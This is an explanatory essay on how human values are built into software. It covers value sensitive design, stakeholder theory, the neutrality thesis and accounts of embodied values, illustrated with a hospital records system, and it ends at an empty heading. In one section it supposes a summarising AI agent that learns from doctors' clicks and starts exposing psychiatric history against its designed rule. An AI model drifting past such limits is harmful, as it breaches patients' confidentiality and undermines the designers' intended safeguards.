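# How human values are built into software and how conflicts between them are handled

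## What counts as a value and who counts as a stakeholder

Software designers decide who can see a piece of information, what a program does by default and which people it suits best. These technical decisions also affect people's privacy, safety and chances of fair treatment, whether or not the designers considered these effects. Researchers in human-computer interaction (the study of how people use computers) and the philosophy of technology have developed methods for making such decisions deliberately. Their two basic terms are *value* and *stakeholder*, which they do not all define the same way.

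Doctors and patients are both stakeholders in a hospital's electronic records. An emergency doctor wants to see a patient's allergies and current medication within seconds. The patient wants that too, but would also like an old psychiatric admission to stay hidden from the receptionist, a neighbour who works in billing and any future employer. The doctor uses the software all day and can complain when it is slow, while the patient may never use it. In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning give medical records as their example of a common failure: designers have often considered insurance companies, hospitals, doctors and nurses but paid too little attention to patients' privacy.

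In the 1950s Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), argued that technology could help to create a more just society, but only if people took control of it and stopped worshipping their own gadgets. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum complained in 1972 that technical thinking had replaced the question "is it good?" with "will it work?". Several research fields later took up parts of the problem. Computer ethics analysed particular values, social informatics studied systems already in use, computer-supported cooperative work dealt with software for teams, and participatory design gave future users a say in a system's design. Value sensitive design (VSD), which Batya Friedman and her colleagues developed within human-computer interaction, borrows from all of these and covers any value in any setting. *A Survey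 of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) dates VSD's beginnings to the mid-1990s, while *Design for values* (Van de Poel, 2024) puts them in the 1980s.

### Direct and indirect stakeholders

A *direct stakeholder* is a person or organisation that interacts with a system or its output. *Indirect stakeholders* are all others affected by the system's use. In a hospital's records system, doctors and nurses are direct stakeholders, and so is an insurance company that receives only claims data. Patients are indirect stakeholders, even though the records are about them.

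In 2017, Friedman and colleagues slightly loosened the definition of indirect stakeholders to people who never *or rarely* interact with the system as end users. The change matters where hospitals let patients look up their own results. A patient who logs in once a year to read a blood test is a direct stakeholder under the older wording because she interacts with the system's output, but she is hardly an end user in the way a nurse is. Her label matters little as long as nobody leaves her out of the analysis because she rarely logs in.

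The two categories describe relations to a system, so one person can belong to both. A nurse who uses her ward's record system is a direct stakeholder, and because the system also holds her own record, she is an indirect one even before she becomes a patient there. Friedman and colleagues make the point with UrbanSim, a simulation that forecasts how a city region will develop over twenty years or more under different policies. A planner who runs the simulation and lives in the region uses the forecasts at work and is also affected as a resident by the roads that get built. For this reason, one persona in their projects, an invented character that stands for a group of users, may belong to several stakeholder groups, which departs from the usual practice.

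The distinction between direct and indirect stakeholders also doesn't show who has power over a system. A ward clerk who types into the system for eight hours a day is a direct stakeholder with almost no say in it, while a hospital director who never opens a record can cancel the contract. Friedman and colleagues cite assembly-line workers, who may be direct or indirect stakeholders but have no control in either case.

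It is hard to decide who is too remote to count as a stakeholder. A patient's record holds facts about her relatives, researchers may use it to change the treatment of people she will never meet, and taxpayers may be paying for the whole system. Friedman and her colleagues concede that, for some designs, everyone could probably be called an indirect stakeholder. As a rule of thumb, they suggest listing as many groups as possible, then giving priority to those the system affects strongly, especially where a moral issue is at stake, and to large groups it affects somewhat. The 2017 survey also asks designers to give reasons for including a group, and considers the reasons for leaving others out equally important. Where members of a group cannot speak for themselves, as with young children or patients with advanced dementia, representatives or advocates should speak for them. These guidelines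 set no threshold, so a small group with a modest grievance can still be left out, and the only safeguard is that someone has to write down the reason.

There is some evidence that looking for indirect stakeholders changes what designers find. In the Room with a View project, Peter Kahn, Friedman and others studied large displays that would show a live view of a public plaza to office workers without a window. They expected the displays to benefit health, mood and creativity. Early on, the team noticed that people crossing the plaza were indirect stakeholders, since they would appear on the displays without knowing it, so they surveyed 750 passers-by and interviewed 30. More women than men were concerned about their privacy, whether the images would go to a nearby office or to Tokyo, and whether one person or millions would see them. The team also asked some of the same questions of people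 who had watched the display. Men in the plaza were more worried than men who had watched the display, while women's answers did not differ between the two groups.

### Two definitions of value

Friedman and colleagues define a value as whatever a person or group considers important in life, a much wider sense than a thing's price. Their examples include friendship, education, morning tea and a walk in the woods. The current VSD definition, "what is important to people in their lives", is narrower in emphasis because it adds a focus on ethics and morality. The values that VSD researchers most often meet in computer systems include privacy, human welfare, autonomy, accountability and freedom from bias.

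Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft University of Technology, accepts this as a general characterisation but points out that what people consider important can differ from what is morally valuable. Some people find it important to treat others differently because of their race, gender or age, but that does not make discrimination valuable. Van de Poel suggests that values are instead what we have *reason* to value, and this notion seems to him to motivate the whole enterprise.

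Suppose some patients ask the hospital for a setting that keeps doctors of a certain ethnicity away from their records and their beds. On the wide definition, the request expresses a value because it matters to them. The added phrase about ethics and morality does not clearly exclude it, since the phrase indicates a focus rather than a requirement. On van de Poel's definition, the request expresses a wish but not a value, because no good reason supports treating doctors that way. Conversely, if most patients didn't mind strangers reading their files, a hospital designer who went by what people find important would have little to protect, while one using van de Poel's definition could still hold that patients have reason to care.

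In practice, there is less difference than on paper between defining values as what people consider important and defining them as what people have reason to value. Friedman and colleagues insist that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is, so they do not treat an attitude as right just because it is widespread, and their own list of values includes freedom from bias. But they also hold that values depend substantively on people's interests and desires within a culture, and a definition based on these does not by itself exclude prejudice. Researchers can find out what people consider important by asking and watching them, but deciding what people have reason to value requires a moral judgement. Delft Design for Values, the institute at van de Poel's university, makes that judgement when it scrutinises stakeholders' values for their moral acceptability.

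Even what people value is harder to establish than a survey suggests. *Understanding value change* (Van de Poel, 2022) contrasts two research traditions. Many psychologists treat values as part of an individual's personality. Shalom Schwartz's influential theory, for example, lists ten basic values that people everywhere share but rank differently. Some sociologists treat values as collective, as shared ideas of the good that individuals have to take into account whether or not they agree. A social value of this kind may be one that no member of the group personally holds. Van de Poel bases this claim on an analogy with Cristina Bicchieri's work on social norms, which describes how everyone in a group can follow a rule that each privately dislikes, because each believes that the others approve of it. Bicchieri cites surveys from countries such as Sudan and Burkina Faso in which female genital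 cutting is widespread while personal support for it is low.

The same could happen on a hospital ward. If every nurse privately ranks confidentiality above speed but thinks her colleagues do the opposite, they will all put speed first in their work. Private interviews would then reveal a preference for confidentiality, while a week of observation would suggest a preference for speed, which is a good reason to do both. In VSD's empirical studies, researchers do check whether what people say matches what they do.

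### Preferences, norms and requirements

Preference is one of several ideas that are easy to confuse with values. *Normative Ethics*, a textbook chapter for engineers (Van de Poel and Royakkers, 2011), describes preferences as things people want for themselves, and moral values as lasting convictions about what people should strive for in general, for the sake of a good life or a just society. "I want to be rich" expresses a preference. The French revolutionaries held liberty, equality and fraternity as values because they thought these ideals were important for everyone. By this test, a doctor's liking for a dark screen is a preference, and her conviction that no patient should be harmed by a lack of information is a value.

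The test is useful, but it does not replace van de Poel's later appeal to reasons, since a person can sincerely believe that *everybody* ought to discriminate. Other authors draw the line between values and preferences elsewhere, or hardly draw one. Friedman and colleagues count a user's choice of screen colours among "personal values", though they leave open whether moral values should outrank such personal values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, preferentialists hold that only the satisfaction of individual preferences has value in itself, although few people would extend this to every preference. A designer who sharply separates values from preferences has therefore taken a position, though a common and convenient one.

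*Norms* are rules about what people must, may or must not do. Safety is a value in road traffic, and the Dutch rule that drivers give way to traffic from the right is one of the norms that serve it. Van de Poel and Royakkers describe values as ends and norms as the means of achieving them, which is hard to do without norms. In their view, a norm that serves no value has no point, and they give the example of an imaginary rule that all bicycle bells must be blue, which cyclists would largely ignore.

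A *design requirement* is more concrete still, because it states what the product has to do. In the hospital, confidentiality is a value, and "Staff open only the records of patients they are treating" is a norm that serves it. A requirement might be that the software checks the duty roster before it displays a record and logs every exception. Separating these levels helps clarify disagreements. A doctor who objects to the roster check may care about confidentiality as much as anyone but think the check will fail when she covers for a colleague at night.

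Some things are valuable only as means, and it is disputed whether privacy is one of them. The usual defence of privacy is *instrumental*. If a patient's HIV diagnosis becomes public, for example, an employer may refuse to hire him and an insurer may refuse to cover him. On that defence, a law that reliably prevented both harms would weaken the case for secrecy. Van de Poel and Royakkers also present the view of the computer ethicist Deborah Johnson, who regards privacy as an essential part of autonomy, which has value in itself. If she is right, a stranger who browses the patient's file wrongs him even if nothing further happens.

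Ease of use is also separate from whether people find a system acceptable. The usability expert Jakob Nielsen imagined a system that detects fraudulent claims for unemployment benefit by asking applicants many personal questions and comparing the answers. It might get excellent usability scores, yet people might still find it unacceptable because it invades their privacy. Hospital software that let any employee find any record in two clicks would also compromise privacy, even though its users might be very happy with it.

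### Designers, projects and stakeholders

Friedman and colleagues distinguish three sources of the values a system might be asked to respect. *Designer values* are those the designers hold personally or professionally. *Explicitly supported project values* are those the project has agreed to promote, often after public negotiation or as a condition of funding, and people can later judge the result against them. *Stakeholder values* are those of the people who use the system or feel its effects, and they may well contradict one another. In the hospital, a programmer might believe that medical data should be open to researchers, the hospital might have committed the project to patient safety and confidentiality, and some patients might care most about keeping information from their families. Even if the programmer's belief is a good one, the project does not necessarily have to serve it.

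These distinctions were important in UrbanSim because its stakeholders had conflicting priorities: environmental sustainability, space for business expansion, affordable housing, property rights, short commutes and minimal government intervention. The team committed the simulation to fairness (in particular, freedom from bias against any group or means of transport), accountability and democracy. It let stakeholders select the measures relevant to their own concerns rather than favouring some of those priorities itself. The designers leaned towards protecting the environment, but the project called for even-handed treatment of environmental and economic aims, so the team scheduled periodic design reviews to check that the project's values were given enough weight.

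As a further precaution, the 2017 survey recommends that researchers describe their own background and perspective. In its example, a team working on recorded interviews from the Rwanda tribunal listed its members' countries and professions and stated that the team was independent of the Rwandan government and the United Nations. Readers can then judge where a slant might come from.

Project values can also settle technical questions that the designers' own preferences would not. UrbanSim needed a finer spatial grid to simulate walking as a means of transport than it would have needed for cars alone, and the finer grid placed heavy demands on the software. Some stakeholders cared a great deal about walkable neighbourhoods and others did not. The team could justify the extra work whatever its members thought of walking, because leaving out pedestrians would have favoured one means of transport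 over another and left a significant number of residents without an answer to a question that mattered to them.

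## Whether software can carry values of its own

Philosophers of technology disagree about whether a city simulation that leaves out pedestrians is itself unfair, or whether only the people who built it and rely on it are. The answer affects how a hospital responds when employees read records without a legitimate reason. If only people have values, the obvious remedy is to train and discipline the employees. If a records system can itself be bad for confidentiality, someone can discover this by examining the system before anyone misuses it.

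### The neutrality thesis

The American National Rifle Association's slogan "Guns don't kill people, people kill people" expresses the *neutrality thesis*, the view that technology is neither good nor bad and that only its use can be. Few philosophers defend the thesis explicitly, but Joseph Pitt of Virginia Tech does so in Kroes and Verbeek's essay collection *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts* (2014). "Technological artifacts do not have, have embedded in them, or contain values," he writes. Pitt accepts that people build things with ends in mind, but he defines a value as a person's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates that person to act. A bridge has no motives, so it cannot have values in this sense.

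Pitt recognises that such a definition could decide the question in advance, so he also argues from examples. If a road bridge embodied its builder's prejudice, he argues, we should be able to point to the prejudice on the blueprint. The blueprint gives the height of the arch and the depth of the roadbed, but nothing in it marks one as a moral choice and the other as plain engineering. We can't point to the prejudice in the finished bridge either, because it consists of brick and stone.

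Pitt also argues that too many people shape any product. A company bids for a contract, a design team argues over proposals, managers amend the winning one, and the production and marketing departments make further changes. Each decision involves values, including money and elegance as well as moral ones. If the product embodied all of these values, singling one out would be arbitrary. Pitt relies more on this argument than on his flat denial that artefacts embody values. Even if they did, he thinks, saying so would tell us nothing significant.

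He also suspects that people who blame machines want to escape responsibility. When a car's brakes fail and it hits a child, the fault lies with a driver who neglected maintenance or with whoever made or inspected the brakes badly. Similarly, a billing clerk at the hospital who reads her neighbour's file has a poor excuse if she says "the system let me do it".

Pitt is right about the clerk, but a system can be defective and its user at fault at the same time. The blueprint argument would also imply that a bridge has no function, because nobody can point to the function in the stone, and that a contract cannot be unfair, because unfairness has no colour or weight. The argument from the number of values is harder to dismiss, because anyone who thinks that artefacts embody values has to explain why a particular artefact embodies one value rather than the many others that influenced its making.

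*Artifacts and affordances* (Tollon, 2021) also discusses a weaker version of the neutrality thesis, taken from Martin Peterson and Andreas Spahn. A terrorist presses a button on a suitcase that he believes contains an atomic bomb. If it does, ten million people die, and if it doesn't, nobody is hurt. His intention and movement are the same in both cases, but the presence of the bomb changes the moral evaluation of his act. Technology can also change what people care about. Microwave ovens made it easy to heat a frozen meal for one, and on Tollon's account people came to value eating alone more. A defender of neutrality can accept both points, because a technology can influence values without embodying them.

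### Winner's bridges

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1980) made the best-known case against the view that technology is neutral. He argued that people can judge machines and structures by the forms of power and authority they embody, as well as by their efficiency and environmental effects. A device's design can embody power by settling a dispute within a community, or a technology can require, or at least fit well with, particular political relationships. Hospital software could do both. If it lets consultants but not nurses correct a medication list, it settles an argument about who is in charge. If it uses a single central database, somebody needs authority over everyone's access.

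Winner's most famous example is a set of low road bridges on Long Island, near New York. He counts about two hundred, some with only nine feet of clearance at the kerb. Winner says Robert Moses, who built roads and parks in New York from the 1920s to the 1970s, made them low on purpose so that buses could not pass underneath. People without cars, who were mostly poor and often Black, would then have trouble reaching the beaches. In the preface to a later edition of *The Whale and the Reactor*, Winner adds that the planner Lee Koppelman recalled Moses wanting to keep poor inner-city residents away from the new park at Jones Beach.

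Van de Poel and Kroes report in their chapter of the collection that Bernward Joerges and others have questioned whether Moses had racist reasons for the low bridges and whether the bridges prevented people from reaching the beaches by public transport. Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper put the words "urban legends" in the title of their 1999 article about the case. A colleague's recollection is weak evidence of Moses's motive and doesn't establish which routes buses could take.

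Van de Poel and Kroes therefore treat the story as a thought experiment, since a city builder could conceivably do what Winner describes. That possibility is enough to challenge the claim that artefacts can *never* embody values, though it doesn't show how often they do. Pitt argues that even if the story is true, the prejudice would be Moses's and not the bridges'. If a manufacturer saw a market for lower, cheaper buses and sold them, nobody would look for Moses's values in the buses.

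### Intended, embodied and realised values

Van de Poel and his Delft colleague Peter Kroes need only one good counterexample to refute the neutrality thesis, and most of their argument is about what would count as one. They start from the idea that if a thing is valuable, people have reasons to respond to it positively, for instance by admiring, protecting or using it. These reasons must come from the thing itself. Someone who has promised to give a friend a vase has a reason to protect it, but that reason comes from the promise and would be the same if the vase were ugly.

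Next they set aside usefulness, since defenders of neutrality agree that a knife is useful for cutting. Its usefulness gives a person a reason to use it only if she has a reason to cut something, and that reason doesn't come from the knife. The value in dispute must therefore be *final*, meaning that a thing is valuable for its own sake and not merely as a means.

A final value can still depend on a thing's relations to other things. A mother's wedding ring is precious because it was hers, and the last surviving vase of a period is precious because the others are gone. Philosophers call such value *extrinsic*. Van de Poel and Kroes need this category because an artefact is a physical object with a function, which it has only in relation to human purposes. Moral value therefore can't be found in the material alone, which explains why Pitt finds none in the brick and stone.

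Not every relation that gives an artefact value is relevant to design. The guillotine that killed Louis XVI may have historical value, but its designer didn't give it that value. Van de Poel and Kroes count only value that results from an artefact's designed properties, though they accept that the setting in which people use it can help or hinder that value. On their account, an artefact embodies a value if its designed properties have the potential to contribute to that value in appropriate circumstances *because* its designers designed it for that value.

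Their main example is a sea dike. Its function is to stop the land behind it from flooding, which is almost the same as keeping the people there safe. A knife, by contrast, may serve somebody's health when it cuts bread, but health is not part of its function, and knife makers do not normally design for it. An artefact can also embody a value that is not its function, as a chemical plant embodies safety if its engineers designed it to make accidents unlikely. Good intentions are not enough to give an artefact a value. A pacemaker that is more likely to kill its wearer than to save him does not embody concern for life, even if its designers meant it to.

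Van de Poel and Kroes can support their contrast between the dike and the knife by pointing to the design requirements and legal norms for dikes, which refer to safety. The contrast therefore does not depend only on wording, although one could describe a dike as a thing that holds back water and a bread knife as a thing that helps to feed people. This evidence is also the best available reply to Pitt's argument from the number of values, because many values influence the making of a dike but only a few lead to requirements that engineers can check.

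The account distinguishes three kinds of value. The *intended value* is what the designers hope to achieve, the *embodied value is* the intended value that also results when people use the artefact properly, and the *realised value* is what results in practice. Suppose that the hospital's designers add the duty-roster check to protect confidentiality. If the check works whenever nurses use their own logins, the software embodies confidentiality. If logging in takes so long that the whole ward shares one login, the software still embodies confidentiality, but the hospital realises little of it. If a programming error switches the check off in two departments, the software does not embody confidentiality there, and the hospital needs to correct the code rather than the nurses' habits.

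The weak point in van de Poel and Kroes's account is its reliance on "proper use". Designers could claim to have embodied almost any value by assuming that people will use their product in an unrealistic way, such as logging out each time they look up from the screen. Van de Poel and Kroes admit this and ask designers to anticipate how people will really behave. They consider values harder to realise in practice than to embody.

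### Klenk's objections and the affordance account

The philosopher Michael Klenk has raised two objections to giving designers' intentions this role, and Tollon accepts both. The first is that embodied values become hard to know, because nobody can see an intention and the same design choice fits many of them. A designer may choose wood because it is cheap, local or pleasant to touch. Documents help with this objection, but they do not solve the second, which concerns copies. If an engineer reproduces someone else's device for a purpose of her own, two physically identical objects have different intentional histories, and it is unclear whose intentions count. Such copies are routine in software. Two hospitals could install the same open-source program, one to protect patients and the other to speed up billing, and run identical code.

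The other objection is that, on this account, embodied values cannot change. If an artefact gets its value from the intentions behind its design, nothing that happens later can give it a new one, and it can lose its original value only by ceasing to work. Yet people constantly put things to new uses. Klenk mentions portable cassette players, which some owners used to listen to sermons.

Van de Poel has since replied to the second objection by broadening the idea of design. In his view, users redesign a product when they both work out a new way of using it and pass that on to others, even if its physical form stays the same. Merely using it in an odd way is not enough. This lets embodied values change, but it makes "designer" a very broad term. It also leaves the problem of knowledge unsolved, since there are now more people whose intentions one has to discover. Software teams often have less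 difficulty with this than someone who finds an old chair, because they keep specifications and records of changes.

Klenk prefers to ask what an artefact enables people to do, without appealing to intentions. He uses the psychologist James Gibson's concept of an *affordance*, a possibility for action that an environment offers an animal. A flat, rigid surface at knee height affords sitting, but a child's knees are lower than an adult's, so the affordance depends on the person as well as the surface. According to Klenk, an artefact embodies a value if and only if it gives certain people an ability in certain conditions, and there is a reason to respond to that ability positively (for a positive value) or negatively (for a negative one). An assault rifle enables people to kill easily, which gives everyone a reason to oppose it. It would still have this affordance if it lay untouched on a shelf,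 so its value does not depend on anyone using it.

On this account a dike embodies safety because people can live behind it without drowning, and nobody has to consult the engineers' papers to establish this. A knife is a harder case because it affords both slicing bread and stabbing people, which raises Pitt's complaint about too many values in another form. Strictly speaking, even spoons afford killing, and Klenk discusses a comic film in which a murderer spends years trying to kill his victim with one. He replies that affordances come in degrees, which depend on how many people gain the ability, how likely they are to succeed if they try, and how normal the circumstances are in which they could. This deals with the spoon but requires a judgement about what is "normal", which Klenk concedes probably can't be defined without appealing to practical interests. That is tolerable in the hospital's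 case, because everyone there can tell normal circumstances, such as a billing clerk having a free afternoon, from abnormal ones, such as a burglar having stolen three passwords.

Tollon broadly agrees with Klenk but thinks that Klenk treats affordances too much in isolation from the people who perceive them. A glass of water affords drinking to everyone, but it attracts only the thirsty. He suggests two additions. The first is how *meaningful* an affordance is to someone, given her history and concerns. One walker sees a path as a way out of the forest, while another sees it as the way home. The second is an affordance's *force*, or how strongly it invites or demands an action. A handgun and an assault rifle both make lethal force possible, but he considers the rifle more demanding because its makers designed it to be as lethal as possible. This makes designers' intentions relevant again,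 though he could have made the point with the rifle's range and rate of fire. He also cites British pension schemes. Workers could join or stay out under either arrangement, but enrolling them unless they opted out raised participation among eligible private-sector employees by 37%.

Force is the more useful addition for software because so much depends on defaults. Suppose one records system opens on a patient's full history, and another on current medication with a button for the rest. Both give the doctor the same abilities, so a simple list of affordances would not distinguish them. But a doctor in a hurry will read about an old psychiatric admission in the first system and probably not in the second. Meaningfulness is harder to build in because designers seldom know which patients' names will mean something to a particular clerk.

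### The objection from co-production

Johnson and Verdicchio (2024) argue in *The sociotechnical entanglement of AI and values* that it is a mistake to look for values somewhere in the artefact, as all these accounts except Pitt's do. They treat AI as a special case of technology in general. Scholars who study technology and society use the term *co-production* to mean that technology and social life, including moral values, continually shape each other. On this view, values are not finished objects that an engineer could insert into a machine. Respect for persons, for example, had no connection with medicine until the 1970s, when people began to take it to mean that doctors need patients' informed consent before involving them in experiments.

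Their clearest evidence comes from an experiment by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker, who ran an explicitly gender-neutral advertisement for jobs in science and technology on a social network. Fewer women than men saw it. The network held an automatic auction each time a user loaded a page, and the outcome depended mainly on the highest bid. Younger women are valuable customers for many products, so advertisers bid more to reach them, which made it more expensive to show them any advertisement. The code did not have to mention gender to produce this result. The skew came from the algorithm together with advertisers' budgets, consumer habits and ideas about what women buy, so inspecting the code alone would not have revealed it.

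Johnson and Verdicchio also use the Iron Dome, Israel's anti-missile system, to argue against van de Poel. They suppose that its designers intended it to protect Israeli lives and that it does so until Hamas finds a way to get missiles through, although nobody has changed the code. They ask whether the value has then left the system and, if so, who removed it. Other people regard the same system as an instrument of domination. In Johnson and Verdicchio's view, people *attribute* values to a technology because of its effects on things they care about, and different people do so differently.

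Van de Poel's answer to the first part is that an embodied value is a potential, which an enemy can stop from being realised, just as an exceptional storm can flood the land behind a good dike. This answer gets weaker as the new form of attack becomes more common. If most attacks take that form, the system no longer protects people in the circumstances it was built for, and the phrase "appropriate circumstances" does not specify when that point is reached.

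The deeper disagreement is about what a value is. Johnson and Verdicchio use the wide definition, on which values are what people consider important, so they naturally locate values in people. Van de Poel ties values to reasons, and a system can give people reasons to object before anyone has noticed a problem. For example, software that hides some patients' allergies is dangerous from the day the hospital installs it, even if everyone praises it. The co-production objection is therefore strong against the idea that engineers add fixed values to code, but weaker against the claim that a system, in its setting, can be better or worse for people.

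They criticise Klenk more sharply for placing affordances in the artefact, when affordances are relations between an artefact and its user. This objection alone may not defeat Klenk's view, since whether a mushroom is poisonous also depends on who eats it, and people still sensibly call the mushroom poisonous. They also have a more practical worry, that attention to users leaves out everyone else a system affects. In the job advertisement case, the users were the companies that bought advertising space, and the women who never saw the advertisement were indirect stakeholders.

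### Bias that nobody intended

Unintended bias is a good test of these accounts, because designers often do harm without meaning to. In 1996 Batya Friedman and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum defined bias in computer systems as systematic and unfair discrimination against some people in favour of others, and distinguished three kinds. *Preexisting bias* comes from social institutions, practices and attitudes. *Technical bias* comes from technical constraints or from how programmers solve a technical problem. *Emergent bias* appears only in use, when knowledge, the population or its values have changed since the system was designed.

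All three kinds of bias could occur in the hospital. The bias is preexisting if doctors have long been quicker to write "drug-seeking" in the notes of poor patients, and the new software turns the remark into a red banner on the first screen. It is technical if the software cuts surnames off after fifteen letters, so that patients with long names may end up with two incomplete records, one of which lacks their allergies. It is emergent if the software prints appointment letters in only one language, which nearly all patients could read when the programmers wrote the software but many cannot read ten years later.

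Pitt would trace all three to people. Doctors wrote the remarks, a programmer failed to test long names, and a manager never checked whether patients understood their letters. This is a sound way to assign responsibility, although the original designers of the letters may have done nothing wrong. It is less helpful to a hospital choosing between two programs by equally careful teams when only one program cuts names short. The hospital has a good reason to prefer the other program because of what it does. Pitt can insist that the programs differ in effects and not in values, but the hospital needs to know about the difference either way.

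The account based on intentions does worse. It implies that the software does not embody unfairness, because nobody designed it to be unfair to people with long names. Van de Poel discusses a similar case, a recommender system whose designers wanted to serve its customers but which systematically confines them to opinions like their own. He keeps the condition about intentions because without it every bread knife would embody killing. He says that designers who learn of a systematic harm acquire a duty to redesign the product, and that until they do, it *fails to embody* a positive value rather than embodying a negative one. But a pocket calculator also fails to embody fairness and harms nobody, and a hospital needs a way to distinguish it from the faulty records system.

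Klenk's account can explain how the software itself carries a value. The software lets a doctor see the allergies of patients with short names more reliably than those of patients with long names, and there is reason to object to this whatever the programmers intended. The account also covers the appointment letters, because Klenk's definition includes the conditions of use, so the value changes when the patients change, even though the code stays the same. But the account needs a supplement to cover bias. Klenk defines value by the abilities an artefact gives people, while bias is a difference in how groups fare, and the patients who fare badly here may never use the system.

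Co-production is most illuminating when a bias has several sources, as with the banner. Removing the banner would be easy, but doctors would still read the remark underneath, so the hospital would also have to change how they write about poor patients. Johnson and Verdicchio accept that redesign solves some problems. The shortened surnames are one example, since a few lines of code would fix them.

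### Van de Poel's extension to AI systems

In 2020 van de Poel extended his account from single artefacts to whole systems, with AI in mind. An ordinary hospital records system consists of artefacts (computers and programs), people, and *institutions*, his term for the formal and informal rules that people follow. AI adds two components. *Artificial agents* are programs or robots that act with some autonomy, interact with their surroundings and adapt to them. *Technical norms* are rules in computer code that regulate those agents much as institutions regulate people.

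He applies the same test to every component except the people. An institution embodies a value if its makers designed it to serve that value and it does so when everyone concerned follows it. For example, the Dutch rule that people must drive on the right or be fined embodies traffic safety. People have values and can build them into things, but they do not embody values in this sense, because nobody designed them. They can also step outside their roles, which can cause harm but sometimes prevent it. A nurse can ignore the roster check and use another login, but she can also notice that the wrong patient's record is on the screen.

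Artificial agents bring a new difficulty because they can lose a value as they learn. Suppose the hospital uses an agent to summarise records, and its designers have taught it to leave out psychiatric history unless it is relevant. If the agent also learns from what doctors click on, and doctors click on psychiatric history out of curiosity, the agent may start including it in every summary. Van de Poel calls this *disembodying* a value. He suggests that it may be better to build values into technical norms than into the agents themselves, and that designers might make some of these norms impossible for the system to alter. In the hospital, one such norm could block psychiatric notes for anyone not treating the patient, whatever the agent has learned. He also wants people to keep monitoring and redesigning such systems, since adaptation and unforeseen effects can undo the original design.

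On van de Poel's account, a whole system embodies a value if it furthers that value because of the components someone designed for it. Not every component has to contribute, which is sensible because hardly anyone designs a hospital from scratch, including its software, staff rules and habits. Johnson and Verdicchio read van de Poel as though he put values into code by repeatedly revising it. That reading is hard to reconcile with his account, which counts people and their rules as parts of a system. Their objection does apply to his reliance on intentions, which remains when the account is extended to whole systems. In the case of the job advertisements, the unfair result came from components that nobody had designed for it, so his definition still cannot describe the whole system as embodying unfairness.

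### What designers would do differently

Each account would give designers a different starting point. In the case of the billing clerk who can type in her neighbour's surname and read about his psychiatric admission, designers who followed Pitt would think first about people. They would ask who may look at what, who trains the clerks, and which manager answers for a breach. They could still restrict the search, since some tools serve people's ends better than others. But they would justify the restriction by naming the people whose ends it serves, and would not call the software itself good or bad.

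On van de Poel and Kroes's account, the designers would record confidentiality as an aim before writing any code, describe the proper use of the search, and test whether it protects patients when clerks use it that way. They would also record their reasons. Otherwise, a later team that found a delay in the search might remove it as a fault, not knowing it was there to discourage browsing.

Designers following Klenk would start by setting the aims aside. One of them would log in with an ordinary billing account and see what a curious person could learn in five minutes, then do the same with a receptionist's account and a porter's. Tollon would have them check the defaults too. A screen that opens with the billing clerk's own unpaid claims invites less snooping than an empty search box that accepts any name, even if she can still reach the box from a menu.

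Designers who took co-production seriously would ask why the billing department has access to whole records. Perhaps insurers reject claims without a diagnosis, and the hospital found it easiest to show clerks everything. The hospital would then have to negotiate with the insurers about what a claim must contain, which no programmer can do alone. The designers would also expect patients' idea of confidentiality to change with the system. Patients who get used to reading their own records online may start to ask who else has read them.

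## Value sensitive design and its methods

In their 2006 chapter, Batya Friedman and her colleagues argue that a technology's features make some activities and values easier to realise and others harder, but that the outcome depends on what its users are trying to do. A screwdriver, for example, is good for turning screws and bad as a pillow, but someone can also use it to dig up weeds. Their position falls between the view that designers simply inscribe values into a technology and the view that social forces alone decide its effects.

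Value sensitive design takes an *interactional stance*, the view that people shape their tools, the tools shape people's lives, and people respond by changing the tools or their own habits. Friedman and Hendry (2019), in *Value Sensitive Design*, describe a newspaper that installed a computer system which let editors open reporters' drafts without asking. When the reporters found out, some began keeping unfinished stories in files with obscure names, which gave them back some privacy without any change to the software. Nurses who find the hospital's duty-roster check too slow will probably find ways around it too.

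On this view, a design team should expect unforeseen effects and keep studying a system after people start to use it. It may also decide to build nothing. Friedman and Hendry imagine a team that examines electronic voting machines, finds no reliable way to trace who has handled the votes, and recommends going back to the old mechanical, paper-based system. They accept that a technology's features can embody values "at least to some extent", without requiring that the designers intended those values. In that respect, VSD is closer to Klenk's affordance account than to van de Poel and Kroes's account.

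Value sensitive design began with work in 1992 by Friedman and the developmental psychologist Peter Kahn, who analysed human and machine agency and what it implied for designing computer systems responsibly. They called for research on how people reason about morality. The name "value-sensitive design" first appeared in a 1996 article by Friedman. Three years later, she and Kahn joined the computer scientist Alan Borning at the University of Washington, where they founded a laboratory for it. Most of the early projects concerned information technology, but engineers have since used the approach for wastewater treatment and wind parks.

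Kahn's field influenced the theory. VSD assumes that people everywhere hold certain values but express them differently. For example, Inuit families living in an igloo have no separate rooms, but their conventions protect some forms of privacy. Friedman and colleagues present this assumption as a finding of psychology and anthropology, not as a philosophical claim, and they apply it only to some values. Whether it holds also depends on how a researcher describes a value, since "privacy" is found in many more cultures than "a bedroom of one's own".

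### Three kinds of investigation

VSD combines three kinds of investigation. In a *conceptual* investigation, the team works out whom a system affects, which values are at stake and what those values mean. In an *empirical* investigation, the team studies people, using methods that range from interviews and surveys to experiments and heart rate measurements. In a *technical* investigation, the team studies the technology itself to find out how an existing mechanism helps or hinders a value, or to design a mechanism that supports the value better. For example, some video systems for office teams blur the images of colleagues, which favours individual privacy, while others show clearly who is there and what they are doing, which favours the group's awareness of its members.

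Conceptual work can reveal that people mean different things by the same word. Friedman, Kahn and Daniel Howe analysed trust as a relation between people, in which someone who trusts is vulnerable to others but believes that they would not harm her even though they could. An American report on computer security used the same word for systems that perform as expected. A hospital's software could be perfectly reliable, and so trustworthy in the second sense, while patients had good reason to distrust the staff who used it.

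Each kind of investigation can correct the other two. Suppose the hospital's team defines confidentiality as keeping outsiders away from the records. The team might then learn from interviews that patients worry less about hackers than about a neighbour who works in billing, which would make the definition too narrow. The team might next inspect the software and find that its log stores only a user's name and the time, so nobody could tell whether the user opened a record for a legitimate reason or out of curiosity. The designers would then have to improve the log or promise patients less.

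Critics have objected that VSD requires teams to begin with the conceptual investigation, and so with the researchers' own ideas about which values matter. Friedman and Hendry call this a misreading, since a project may begin with any of the three investigations. In practice many projects do begin with the conceptual one, so they risk relying too much on the researchers' ideas, even if VSD does not require that order.

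### Informed consent and browser cookies

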